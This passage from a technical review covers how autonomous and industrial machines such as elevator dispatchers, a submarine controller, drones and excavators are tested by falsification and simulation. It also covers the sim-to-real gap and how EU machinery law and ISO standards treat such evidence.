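To evaluate DARIO, Arrieta and colleagues put 81 small faults, such as a changed comparison or arithmetic sign, into the dispatcher one at a time. They simulated a ten-floor building in Madrid with six elevators, using ten theoretical days and four days of recorded traffic. The table shows how often the verdicts of the best of their five models, a regression tree, agreed with those from a comparison against the older version. The last column, calculated from their published fault counts, shows how often an oracle that passed every test would have agreed.

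| Trained on | Tested on | DARIO | Always "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical days | Theoretical days | 87% | 75% |
| Theoretical days | Recorded days | 75% | 77% |
| Recorded days | Recorded days | 79% | 77% |
| Recorded days | Theoretical days | 25% | 75% |

An agreement of 79 percent is hardly better than an oracle would achieve by passing every test. DARIO was still more useful in that case because it caught 98 percent of the failures, though it also raised false alarms. In the last row, it marked practically every test as failed. Arrieta and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of day contain different traffic. For instance, the theoretical days have a lunch rush between 12 and 3 pm, while some companies work straight through from 7 am to 3 pm.

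Comparison with older software has two weaknesses, which a learned oracle also has. On any one day, the comparison flagged only 18 to 26 of the 81 faults, so most did not lengthen waiting times enough to notice. It also can't detect a fault that both versions share.

An oracle for buildings in use needs different inputs from one for simulations, because nobody records passengers' weights in daily operation and only some installations can report how far each passenger travelled. Wang and colleagues tested a method based on quantum circuits using four days of data from a real installation. It predicted waiting times better than the kind of model DARIO uses, and its accuracy did not fall with fewer inputs.

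### Two nearly identical days

Valle, Riccio and colleagues (2025) point out in *An industrial experience report on applying search-based boundary input generation* that requirements about optimal behaviour are hard to write in STL. Their tool, LiftJanus, does not need to be given a correct waiting time, because it compares the dispatcher's results on two passenger lists that are almost the same. It searches for pairs with very different longest waits by changing a few details, such as one passenger's weight or how full an elevator can be before that passenger waits for the next one.

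Some long waits are unavoidable, such as when a passenger presses the button just after an elevator has left and all the others are busy. LiftJanus therefore tries to repair each pair by searching the dispatcher's 40 to 80 settings for a combination that keeps both waits below the building's limit, which would show that a shorter wait was possible.

The researchers tested LiftJanus on two real buildings with recorded traffic and examined the 40 worst pairs from each. The longest waits differed by 247 seconds on average in the first building and 186 in the second. LiftJanus repaired 61 of the 80 pairs, which reduced the average differences to 26 and 13 seconds. A version that made changes without using the results of earlier tests found much smaller differences.

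A repair is weaker evidence of a fault than a violated formula, because the tool chooses the new settings after the two passenger lists are known, and the same settings might lengthen the wait on other days. Valle and colleagues leave it to Orona's engineers to find settings that work for all traffic. Both engineers who work on the dispatcher found the pairs useful and said they would be very unlikely to find such pairs by hand.

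### Shortening a failed test

*Delta debugging* automatically shortens a failed test, which makes it easier to find the cause of one long wait in a simulated day with thousands of passengers. It cuts everything after the failure, removes half of what remains and runs the test again. If the failure still occurs, it cuts more; otherwise, it restores some of what it removed. LiftJanus does this before it starts searching. In one case, this shortened the list from 3,769 passengers to 340 without changing the longest wait, and the search took 7 hours instead of 72.

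This method works only if the same test always gives the same result. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, extended it to three systems that behave differently from run to run: Orona's genetic dispatcher, a small rover steered by a neural network, and a robot arm controlled by GR00T. They run the original test several times, group the failures by type and choose one type to reproduce. A shorter test is acceptable if it causes that type of failure often enough and with similar measurements. Repeating every candidate test would take too long, so the faster versions of the method shorten the test first, confirm the failure later and go back if the confirmation fails.

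In one example, a rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions, and the shortened test starts at the 14th. Shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Some of this gain may come from selection, because the method keeps only shortened tests that reproduce the failure often enough, but those tests are still useful to engineers.

### A submarine that has to hold its depth

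The COLREGs govern encounters between ships, but no such code covers the valves, pumps and tanks on board. Chalmers, the Swedish university whose researchers had worked on Volvo's requirements, brought falsification to this machinery. *On Automated Testing of Ship Control and Monitoring System in Submarine* (Hedberg, 2024) describes a six-month project at the shipbuilder Saab Kockums that ended in early 2023. The system monitors and controls equipment throughout the A26 submarine. It runs on *programmable logic controllers*, industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors and set outputs. The thesis describes no learned component.

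The main test concerned the hovering controller, which keeps the submarine at a chosen depth by filling and draining ballast tanks. The submarine must stay within a distance $\xi_1$ of that depth $z_0$, and its vertical speed must not exceed $\xi_2$. With $z$ as the depth and $\dot z$ as the vertical speed, the robustness score is

$$\rho = \min_t\ \min\left(1-\frac{|z-z_0|}{\xi_1},\ 1-\frac{|\dot z|}{\xi_2}\right)$$

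Dividing by the limits avoids the scale problem, because each margin is then the share of the permitted error or speed that remains.

The search methods came from earlier falsification research, but much of the rest was new:

- **Inputs.** Instead of pedals, the search varied the chosen depth, the load taken on or put off, and how the density of the seawater changes with depth. Seven numbers described a test.
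- **Software.** Hedberg wrote the falsification program inside Saab's own testing application, without Breach or S-TaLiRo.
- **Speed.** The controller and the simulated submarine both ran on the real control computers, in real time. That allowed only 256 runs per search method, while studies of the same methods on car benchmarks had used 1,000.

None of the four methods found a violation. The table shows how close they came, where 0 is the limit.

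| Search method | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values alternating with random ones | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian optimisation in small regions | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Search along straight lines | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 0.23 | 0.44 |

On average, the three guided methods found tests that scored worse for the submarine, but the simplest method came closest to a violation. It tried all 128 combinations of extreme values for the seven inputs. The worst combination was the shallowest depth with the full load applied in a single step at the earliest permitted moment. This makes physical sense, since a submarine near the surface is also sucked upwards, and a sudden load gives the controller no time to adjust.

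Hedberg thinks more runs were unlikely to find a violation, because the scores of some methods had levelled off. That is a reasonable guess for this model, but the worst run reached 92 percent of the permitted error. The result is therefore reassuring only if the simulated forces are accurate enough for the remaining 8 percent to be a real margin.

The approach transferred less well to the second test, on the liquid-oxygen system. The requirements came from Saab's design documents and are confidential, so Hedberg illustrates them with an invented system in which a heater must run whenever a certain valve is open. Because a valve is either open or closed, Hedberg scored such rules as 1 or −1, which doesn't show how close a run came to breaking them. The search therefore had nothing to guide it, and its 1,000 runs tried extreme and random values. Even fifty components with two settings each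 would have more than $10^{15}$ combinations, far more than the runs could cover.

Ordinary automated tests were more productive. Hedberg turned about 80 percent of the written test procedure for the oxygen system into a script of some 8,000 lines. Running it confirmed a defect that Saab already knew about and exposed several ambiguities in the procedure. Two engineers who judged the system afterwards valued the scripts but thought falsification would be difficult to set up for a complex model. One suggested avoiding most of the combinations by testing each type of component, such as a standard valve, separately.

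### Excavators, pile drivers and haul trucks

Makers and operators of autonomous construction and mining machines mostly rely on keeping people away for safety. Autonomous haul trucks follow mapped routes in closed parts of a mine. Staffed vehicles in the same area carry devices that report their position, and a truck stops if it detects an obstacle or loses radio contact. Excavators and pile drivers work inside a virtual boundary, with sensors that look for people and a supervisor who can stop the machine remotely. The evidence for safety is mostly a risk assessment, tests of the stopping functions and supervised trials on site, within the limits set by machinery law.

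No published study appears to have used falsification on an autonomous excavator, pile driver or haul truck, or proved that a learned controller for one of them is safe. In the closest formal work, researchers in Sweden checked every behaviour of a simplified model of an autonomous wheel loader's route planning and collision avoidance. Such a model leaves out most of what happens when the bucket touches the ground.

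The ground is the first obstacle to better simulation. The force on a bucket depends on moisture, how tightly the soil is packed and buried stones. A simulator can represent soil as many thousands of particles, which is slow, or with a simple force formula, which needs measurements that may not hold a few metres away. Pile-driver operators have even less information, and often discover rock only when the pile stops moving.

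Braking depends on the ground too. A haul truck that can brake at 3 m/s² needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s on level ground. On wet clay, where it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 50 metres. On a downhill slope of 10 percent, gravity reduces the deceleration by almost 1 m/s², so the same truck on the same clay would hardly slow down at all. Stopping can't serve as a fallback there, so the truck has to be slow enough before it reaches the slope.

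Loads vary as well. A cubic metre of loose sand weighs about 1.6 tonnes when dry and may weigh 2 tonnes when wet. At 8 metres from the excavator's centre, the extra 0.4 tonnes has the same tipping effect as 3.2 tonnes at 1 metre. A requirement about tipping must therefore account for the weight in the bucket, the slope and the strength of the ground under the tracks. The machine can measure weight and slope much better than ground strength.

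The machine also changes the site it works on, so a test suite written on Monday may not cover the site as it is on Wednesday. A day's digging can replace a road with a trench and leave a pile of earth that blocks a camera's view. Engineers could scan the site each evening and run new simulations overnight, but at four minutes per run, one processor would finish only 180 in twelve hours. Requirements that do not mention the layout, such as one about people near the machine, stay valid longer.

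### From a hazard to a formula

Such requirements often begin with a *hazard analysis*. In one common method, systems-theoretic process analysis, engineers list the commands a controller can give and identify when it would be dangerous to give each one, not give it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late. For example, giving an excavator the "swing" command is dangerous while a person is within reach.

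This gives a rule but no numbers. Suppose the bucket reaches 8 metres from the machine's centre and the excavator takes up to 2 seconds to stop swinging. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed used for robot arms, covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the excavator must start to stop when the person is at least 11.2 metres from its centre. Engineers might write, "If a person comes within 12 metres, the excavator must stop swinging within 2 seconds and stay still for 5 seconds."

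With $d$ as the person's distance and $\omega$ as the swing speed in degrees per second, and counting anything below 0.5 as still, the formula for a one-minute test is

$$G_{[0,60]}\big(d<12 \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(|\omega|<0.5)\big)$$

At some moment in the next 2 seconds, a period of 5 seconds without swinging must begin. A plausible mistranslation swaps the two inner operators:

$$G_{[0,60]}\big(d<12 \rightarrow G_{[0,2]}\,F_{[0,5]}\,(|\omega|<0.5)\big)$$

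This formula requires only that the excavator is never more than 5 seconds away from a moment of stillness, although it looks almost the same as the correct one and contains all the right numbers. Suppose a person stands 6 metres from the centre while the excavator swings back and forth at up to 30 degrees per second, changing direction every 4 seconds. The excavator is still for an instant at each change of direction, so the wrong formula gives a score of +0.5 instead of the correct −6.

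The English sentence is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the excavator may start again after 5 seconds even if the person is still there. The correct formula rules this out, because "always" applies the rule again at every moment while the person is near. A translator who took "comes within 12 metres" to mean only the moment of crossing the line would write a formula that allows the restart.

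### Restricted English and language models

Engineers can prevent some of these errors by restricting the language. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), they write sentences with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Part of the rule might read "when person_near the excavator shall within 2 seconds satisfy still". The tool converts this into temporal logic by fixed rules, so the same sentence always produces the same operators. But it can't add what the engineer forgot. This sentence leaves out the five seconds, so an excavator that pauses briefly while changing direction could satisfy it.

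Language models accept ordinary sentences, so engineers don't have to learn a restricted language, but this brings back the risk of mistranslation. *DeepSTL* (2021) was an early translator from free English to STL. A lack of examples held such tools back, and Fang, Jin and colleagues provide 16,000 in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*. Companies now also sell AI tools for writing requirements. Imiron's *SpecForge User Guide* describes one that uses Lilo, a language for systems that change over time.

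ARTEMIS, a tool by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), has users check the meaning through examples. It produces several candidate formulas, then shows behaviours that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each behaviour, and the tool discards the formulas that don't match. For the excavator, one answer about the back-and-forth swing would eliminate the swapped formula. If each answer removes half the candidates, four answers are enough to choose among 16.

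On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier tools and cut manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83. The accuracy figure is a ratio, so it could describe a rise from 60 to 94 percent or from 30 to 47 percent. The questions help only if one of the candidate formulas is correct and the user knows the right answer.

Researchers at the March 2026 meeting in Shonan, Japan, came to a similar view of language models. Zheng and colleagues report that the participants considered translation into formal requirements one of the models' most useful tasks, but warned against confusing this help with formal soundness. A program can easily check that a formula is well formed, as both excavator formulas are, but this check does not show whether the formula means what the engineer intended.

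### Formulas from recorded behaviour

Where nobody has written a requirement down, a program can look for one in recordings. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, split this task between two sources. A vision-language model watches a video of a person or animal and lists the events and their order, using a fixed vocabulary such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If something important has no word in the vocabulary, the model must report the gap. It then writes formulas with blanks for the numbers. For pushing a cube, one of them is

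$$F_{[0,H]}\big(\text{moving toward goal and } F_{[0,h]}\,(\text{at goal})\big)$$

The numbers come from the robot's own successful runs. A program uses 70 percent of these runs to fill in the blanks, including $H$, $h$ and what counts as "at goal", and discards formulas that don't fit the other 30 percent. Taking the numbers from the robot makes sense because a video of a human hand shows the order of the steps but gives little information about how fast a particular robot can carry them out.

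The researchers use the formulas as rewards for training. On four tasks, a robot arm trained this way reached the goal at some point in 85.8 percent of runs, compared with 81.5 percent when trained with the reward functions that came with the tasks. It was still at the goal at the end in 67.0 percent of runs, compared with 59.5 percent. These figures measure how useful the formulas were for training, not how often they were correct.

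Successful recordings have a more basic limitation as a source of safety requirements. A recording can count as successful even if the machine took a risk that happened to cause no harm. Recordings also leave out situations that never arose. If nobody walked up to the excavator while it was digging, no program could learn from the recordings that it has to stop when somebody does.

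## Whether failures found in simulation occur on the real machine

Almost all the failures in the preceding sections happened in simulators, which leave out parts of the real world and can include things that don't exist. A *spurious failure* happens in simulation but can't happen on the real machine. It wastes engineers' time or leads them to make the machine more cautious than necessary. A *missed failure* can happen on the real machine but not in the simulator, so no search in simulation will find it, however long it runs. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, attributes both at least partly to the sim-to-real gap and calls field testing the gold standard.

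Searching for violations probably makes spurious failures more common. The search is designed to find low scores, and a simulator bug that makes a foot sink into a stair can lower the score as much as a real fault.

### Where simulators are weakest

Chur and colleagues list friction, deforming materials and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce poorly. Which of them matters most depends on the machine.

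| Machine | Weakest part of the simulation | A failure it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legged robot | Contact and friction under the feet | A foot slides on an oily grating |
| Gripper | Friction and soft materials | A bag of flour sags and slips out |
| Drone | Air flow near walls and the ground | Air from the rotors rebounds and pushes the drone sideways |
| Ship | Water flow near banks and other hulls | Suction draws two ships together in a narrow channel |
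| Machine with cameras | Glare, dirt and noise | Low sun hides an obstacle |
| Machine near people | Human behaviour | A worker steps backwards without looking |

Contact is especially troublesome because a small error can change the outcome completely. A gripper that presses on both sides of a 1-kilogram object with a force of 10 newtons can hold it only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.49. If the simulator uses 0.55 and the real value is 0.45, the robot carries the object in simulation but drops it in reality. If the values are reversed, the failure occurs only in simulation. An error of similar size in the wind force on a ship would usually just shift its path a little.

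The workshop report says that better physics and graphics help within a limited domain but don't generalise. They also do little to help simulate human behaviour, because equations of motion can't predict when a worker will turn round.

### How often simulated failures turn out to be real

Two studies from 2026 checked simulated failures on physical robots. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested how Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system for several drones, handles changes of flight mode, such as when a pilot takes manual control during take-off. The researchers ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, of which 77 failed. The failures fell into eleven distinct cases.

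Three of the eleven were mistakes in the test oracle, which specified the wrong flight mode when the autopilot had used the right one. The researchers flew six of the other eight on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the researchers suspect that the simulator models it poorly. They did not fly the last two cases because they couldn't control GPS conditions outdoors for one and the other might have caused a crash, so some of the most serious failures are the hardest to confirm physically.

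Four out of six is a small sample, but the simulation was worth running, because the system's developers had found only one of the eight over 18 months of simulations and hundreds of real flights.

That study flew only tests that had failed in simulation, so it can't show how many real failures the simulator missed. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) measured both missed and spurious failures on the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers from camera images. The search placed patches of noise in the images, and a selection of the simulated tests was repeated on the physical robot. Of the tests that failed in simulation, 95 percent also failed on the robot, but only 67 percent of the failures on the robot had also occurred in simulation, so the simulator missed real failures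 far more often than it produced spurious ones.

How strongly the 95 percent supports the simulator depends on how often the real robot fails anyway. If the patches made it fail in 80 percent of all tests, picking tests at random would find real failures 80 percent of the time. Simulating a wheeled robot on a marked course also requires only simple physics. For manipulation, ManiGuard's rates of rule violations in simulation were almost uncorrelated with those on a physical arm.

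Older studies suggest that whether a simulated failure occurs on the real machine depends largely on the kind of fault. LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* describes research on the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Of 33 faults from the software's development history, only one needed an accurate simulation to reproduce, because it involved mechanical vibration. But the researchers took these faults from changes to the code, so the sample leaves out problems that can't be fixed in code, such as a worn joint.

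Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues compared simulated tests of the farm robot Oz with industrial field tests. Although the simulated physics was crude, the simulated tests revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. They also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed. A logic error in a navigation program, such as a wrong "if", often shows up in any simulator with walls and a moving robot, but reproducing a foot slip requires a good model of the floor.

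Many robotics developers use simulation despite their doubts about it. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Timperley, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers and found that 85 percent used simulation for testing. The ten challenges it identified include the gap between simulation and reality, poor reproducibility and the resources simulation requires. The study is more than six years old, but one ANYbotics engineer in Khatiri and colleagues' survey still wanted physical trials before a release.

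### The same test with different results

Poor reproducibility means a test can pass on one run and fail on the next. The causes differ between the three systems that Valle and colleagues studied. Orona's elevator simulator always behaves the same way, but the genetic dispatcher makes random choices. On the Leo Rover, the variation comes from the physics engine, the time needed to process each image, and delays in messages between programs. GR00T generates its actions from random noise, so a robot arm can act differently in the same situation.

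GR00T and the dispatcher would also make random choices in operation, so engineers who fix the random numbers to make tests repeatable hide real behaviour. But delays caused by a busy test computer may disappear on another computer, along with the failures they cause.

The best figures on how often simulated tests change verdict when repeated come from cars. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) covered two popular open-source simulators. Valle and colleagues quote its result that up to 74 percent of tests changed verdict in some set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported 1 to 5 percent, depending on the definition of a failure. Because the range is so wide, a team has to measure the rate for its own simulator.

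The 2022 researchers discarded the unstable tests when they built their dataset, but doing so in a safety test would be a mistake. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* notes that drones behave inconsistently mainly in borderline situations, and a search for failures tends to end up in those situations. If a layout makes a drone crash in 10 percent of runs, a single simulation will usually miss the problem. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one crash.

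Repeating runs soon takes a lot of time. When Valle and colleagues shortened failed tests of the rover, they tried between 10 and 40 runs for each full check. On one circuit, the average time to shorten a test rose from about 2 hours to 15 as the number of runs increased. On another circuit, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure in 56 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for those shortened with 30. Increasing the number to 40 brought no consistent improvement.

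### When a score is low enough to trust

Robustness scores offer a more principled way to separate real failures from doubtful ones. If engineers know how much the simulator can differ from reality, they can work out how much the score can be off. Researchers call the closeness between two systems *conformance*.

Let $y(t)$ be a simulated signal and $y'(t)$ the real one for the same input, and suppose they never differ by more than $e$:

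$$|y(t)-y'(t)| \leq e \quad \text{for every } t$$

Suppose also that the margin of each comparison in the formula changes no faster than the signal. For $v<120$, the margin is $120-v$, so an error of 0.5 in $v$ changes it by exactly 0.5. The rest of the score comes from reversing signs and taking minimums and maximums. Reversing a sign doesn't make an error larger. If no number in a list changes by more than $e$, neither does the smallest or the largest. It follows that

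$$|\rho_{\text{real}}-\rho_{\text{sim}}| \leq e$$

For example, a drone might have to stay more than 3 metres from a power line. If its real position is never more than 0.5 metres from the simulated one, then $e=0.5$.

| Closest simulated distance | Simulated score | Possible real score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 | Real failure |
| 2.8 m | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | Undecided |
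| 3.3 m | +0.3 | −0.2 to +0.8 | Undecided |
| 4.0 m | +1.0 | +0.5 to +1.5 | Real pass |

The mathematics is simple and correct, so any doubt concerns the assumptions. The comparison has to use the same input, including disturbances such as wind. The condition on the margins can also fail. If the requirement is about the distance between two drones, and each drone can be 0.5 metres from its simulated position, the distance can be off by 1 metre.

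The assumption that $e$ holds for every test is the hardest to justify. Engineers measure $e$ on runs they can carry out safely, but a search selects extreme situations, where the simulator is likely to be least accurate. The gap may also vary between environments. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) distinguished environments by the size of their gap, using measurements on a four-legged robot, so a value measured on a laboratory floor may not hold in a refinery.

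For some machines, no useful $e$ exists. If a simulated drone passes a box on the left and the real one passes it on the right, the two are several metres apart, although both may be flying safely. The argument suits machines that respond smoothly, such as the submarine that Saab tested.

### Delays and random variation

Timing differences can invalidate the argument even when the simulator is otherwise excellent. If a real drone flies the exact simulated path at 10 m/s but 0.2 seconds late, it is always 2 metres from the simulated drone. With $e=2$, even a score of −2 no longer proves that the real drone would fail.

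*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) therefore uses two tolerances, one for time and one for value. Each point in one signal must have a matching point in the other that is within both tolerances. This makes the late drone a near-perfect match, but a result from simulation then carries over to the real machine for a slightly different formula. For example, the simulated gearbox car breaks its speed limit of 120 only at the end of the 20 seconds, so a real car running half a second late might pass 120 just after the deadline and meet the requirement. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves more generally that signals that are close satisfy formulas that are close, using a distance measure that covers shifts in both time and value.

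A machine that behaves differently from run to run needs a probability instead of a fixed limit. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, require

$$P\big(d(Y_1,Y_2)\leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two systems' signals. Suppose this holds with $\delta=0.05$, and that 95 percent of simulated runs satisfy the formula by more than $\varepsilon$. Each condition can then fail in at most 5 percent of cases, so at least 90 percent of real runs satisfy the formula. Engineers can estimate $\varepsilon$ by conformal prediction, the method that could bound TaxiNet's error. With 99 pairs of simulated and real runs, it is the 95th smallest distance.

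This guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from a known distribution, so it doesn't cover the inputs that falsification finds by searching. Qin and colleagues also give a stricter definition that covers the worst possible input and therefore applies to failures found by falsification. It is much harder to establish, because it would require searching for the input that makes the simulator and the machine behave most differently, with a physical run at every step.

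A more practical approach is to build the measured gap into the simulator. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the gap to the model as uncertainty, then checks controllers against this more pessimistic model. In demonstrations on small wheeled robots and a quadruped, all the hardware runs succeeded. These successes don't show whether the failures found in the pessimistic model would occur on the hardware.

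### Ways to reduce both errors

Engineers can run each test in two simulators, because a flaw in one is unlikely to be in the other. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two driving simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone, but those failures were observed in a digital twin, which is itself a simulation of a particular car. Each search used one simulator and then checked its tests in the other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that this may waste effort on unstable tests.

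Using a second simulator for a robot requires building and tuning a second model of the machine, and it doubles the computing time. Counting only the failures that appear in both simulators also discards real ones. If each simulator reproduced 67 percent of real failures, as in the rover study, and their errors were independent, only 45 percent would appear in both. At least one simulator would reproduce 89 percent, but a team that followed up every failure from either would also have more spurious ones to investigate.

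When engineers rebuild a field failure in simulation, they know the failure really happened, so rebuilding it can also show them what their simulator lacks. *Fail2Progress* (2025) does this for a robot arm that arranges objects, and uses the rebuilt scenes to improve the robot's predictions. It worked well with clean 3D sensor data, but its performance dropped when noise was added. The method can also only be used after a failure, which may already have injured someone.

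Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated machine. This removes doubts about processor speed and message timing, but not about how accurately the simulation models friction or water. The simulation must also run in real time, as it did at Saab and Orona, so engineers can run far fewer tests.

The remaining option is to accept that the simulator is imperfect and use it to choose physical tests. The Drone Response researchers reduced 11,160 simulated tests to six that they flew. This is probably the best use of a limited number of flights, but a team that flies only the tests that failed in simulation will never discover the failures its simulator misses, so it should also fly some tests that passed. If 20 of these were chosen at random and flown without a failure, the team could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the tests that pass in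 simulation fail in reality. Lowering that limit to below 1 percent would take about 300 such flights.

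## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A company that sells a machine has to convince people besides its own engineers that the machine is safe. For most industrial machinery, the law requires a risk assessment, and standards then set how reliable each protective function must be. Both steps are older than neural-network controllers and automated searches for failures.

### From a risk assessment to a failure rate

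The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out how manufacturers assess a machine's risks. The manufacturer works out how people will use the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. It lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. It then reduces the risks in a fixed order, first by removing hazards, for instance by using an arm too weak to hurt anyone, then by adding guards and protective devices, and last by providing warnings and training.

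A scanner that stops an arm when someone comes close performs a *safety function*. Engineers commonly use the standard ISO 13849-1 to set its required reliability, based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If the arm could break bones and works beside people all day, but moves slowly enough for them to step back, the scanner's safety function must meet performance level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

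| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
|---|---|---|
| a | Below 100 | 30,000 |
| b | Below 10 | 300,000 |
| c | Below 3 | 1 million |
| d | Below 1 | 3 million |
| e | Below 0.1 | 30 million |

The last column assumes that the function fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so the probability of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or more with 95 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

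$$e^{-\lambda T} \leq 0.05 \quad\text{or}\quad T \geq \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For level d, that is 3 million hours, or 342 years for one machine. A hundred machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years. If they had one dangerous failure in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

Engineers therefore calculate the reliability from data about the parts. Suppose a stop circuit fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours, which meets only level b. Two such circuits, with an automatic check every day, would both fail on the same day only about 0.00035 times per million hours. But some faults, such as water in the control cabinet, disable both at once. If these make up 5 percent of each circuit's failures, the total rate at which both circuits fail is about 0.19 per million hours, which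 meets level d.

This calculation works for parts that break at random, but a neural network doesn't wear out. If it fails to recognise a person in a dark coat against a dark wall, a second copy of the same network will fail too, so duplicating it doesn't help. Conventional software has the same problem, and the standards handle it by prescribing how to develop, review and test the software, without assigning it a failure rate. Engineers don't yet have an agreed list of such measures for neural networks.

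### Why failures found by search are not a failure rate

A thousand processors, each simulating a hundred times faster than real time, would get through the 3 million hours in 30 hours. The result would apply to the real machine only if the simulator were accurate enough and the simulated situations occurred as often as they do in use. A directed search does not meet the second condition, because it deliberately simulates some situations more often than they occur in use.

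Suppose a warehouse robot meets a narrow gap in one mission out of 1,000, and a search runs 400 tests, half of them with narrow gaps. The robot fails in 100 of the 200 narrow-gap tests and in none of the others. It fails in 25 percent of the tests, but would fail in roughly one real mission out of 2,000.

*Importance sampling* makes this correction by weighting each failure:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

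Here $f_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that situation in real use, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the search selects it. Each narrow test has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so 100 failures in 400 tests give an estimate of 0.05 percent.

Both probabilities are hard to obtain. If narrow gaps really occur in one mission out of 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the tests would not reveal the mistake. Surrealist, the tool used on drones and ANYmal, moves obstacles step by step towards a worse score, so there is no simple $q$ for the layouts it tries. The search must also give every kind of failure some chance of appearing. In the example, 200 ordinary tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent in ordinary missions, 30 times the estimate.

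A failed test can prove that a requirement doesn't hold and can add an unforeseen hazard to the risk assessment, but it can't by itself show that a safety function meets level d.

### Machinery law in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It covers robot arms, legged robots and construction machines, but not ships, aircraft or cars. The manufacturer must keep a technical file with the results of its calculations, tests and inspections. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the data, development, testing and validation. The list of required contents doesn't mention simulation or formal proof. A manufacturer can include both, but no rule sets how much weight an inspector should give them.

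For most machines, manufacturers check the product themselves and declare that it conforms. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Two of them concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so the law permits such functions subject to that assessment.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in use clearly qualifies, but most manufacturers freeze the network after training. In an unofficial reading, Cristal Standards (2025) argues that frozen networks also count, because their unpredictability comes from the training. If that is wrong, a frozen network that detects people may not need an outside assessment. This uncertainty gives designers a practical reason to rely on a conventional scanner for safety.

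Another requirement is that the control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Engineers can write the movement space as a signal temporal logic (STL) formula and monitor whether the machine satisfies it. But a household robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no similarly defined task, so the requirement is hard to apply to it.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should then need only one assessment, and that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

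Trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) are more worried, and say in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. The AI Act's requirements for other high-risk products also start on 2 August 2028, so the delay is not specific to machinery. Their stronger objection is that nobody yet knows what the requirements for machinery will be. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

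The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until there are harmonised standards, which give manufacturers who follow them a legal presumption of conformity. It also advised them to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Falsification could therefore become legally relevant even if no regulation names it, because after an accident a court might ask why a company had not used a well-known search method that would have found the fault.

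### Standards for robots and learned safety functions

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the separation and contact rules for robots working beside people. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its integration into a workplace. Manufacturers show compliance mostly through measurements, practical tests, inspections and document reviews. The standard doesn't require simulation or formal proof, and it has no separate rules for learned safety functions.

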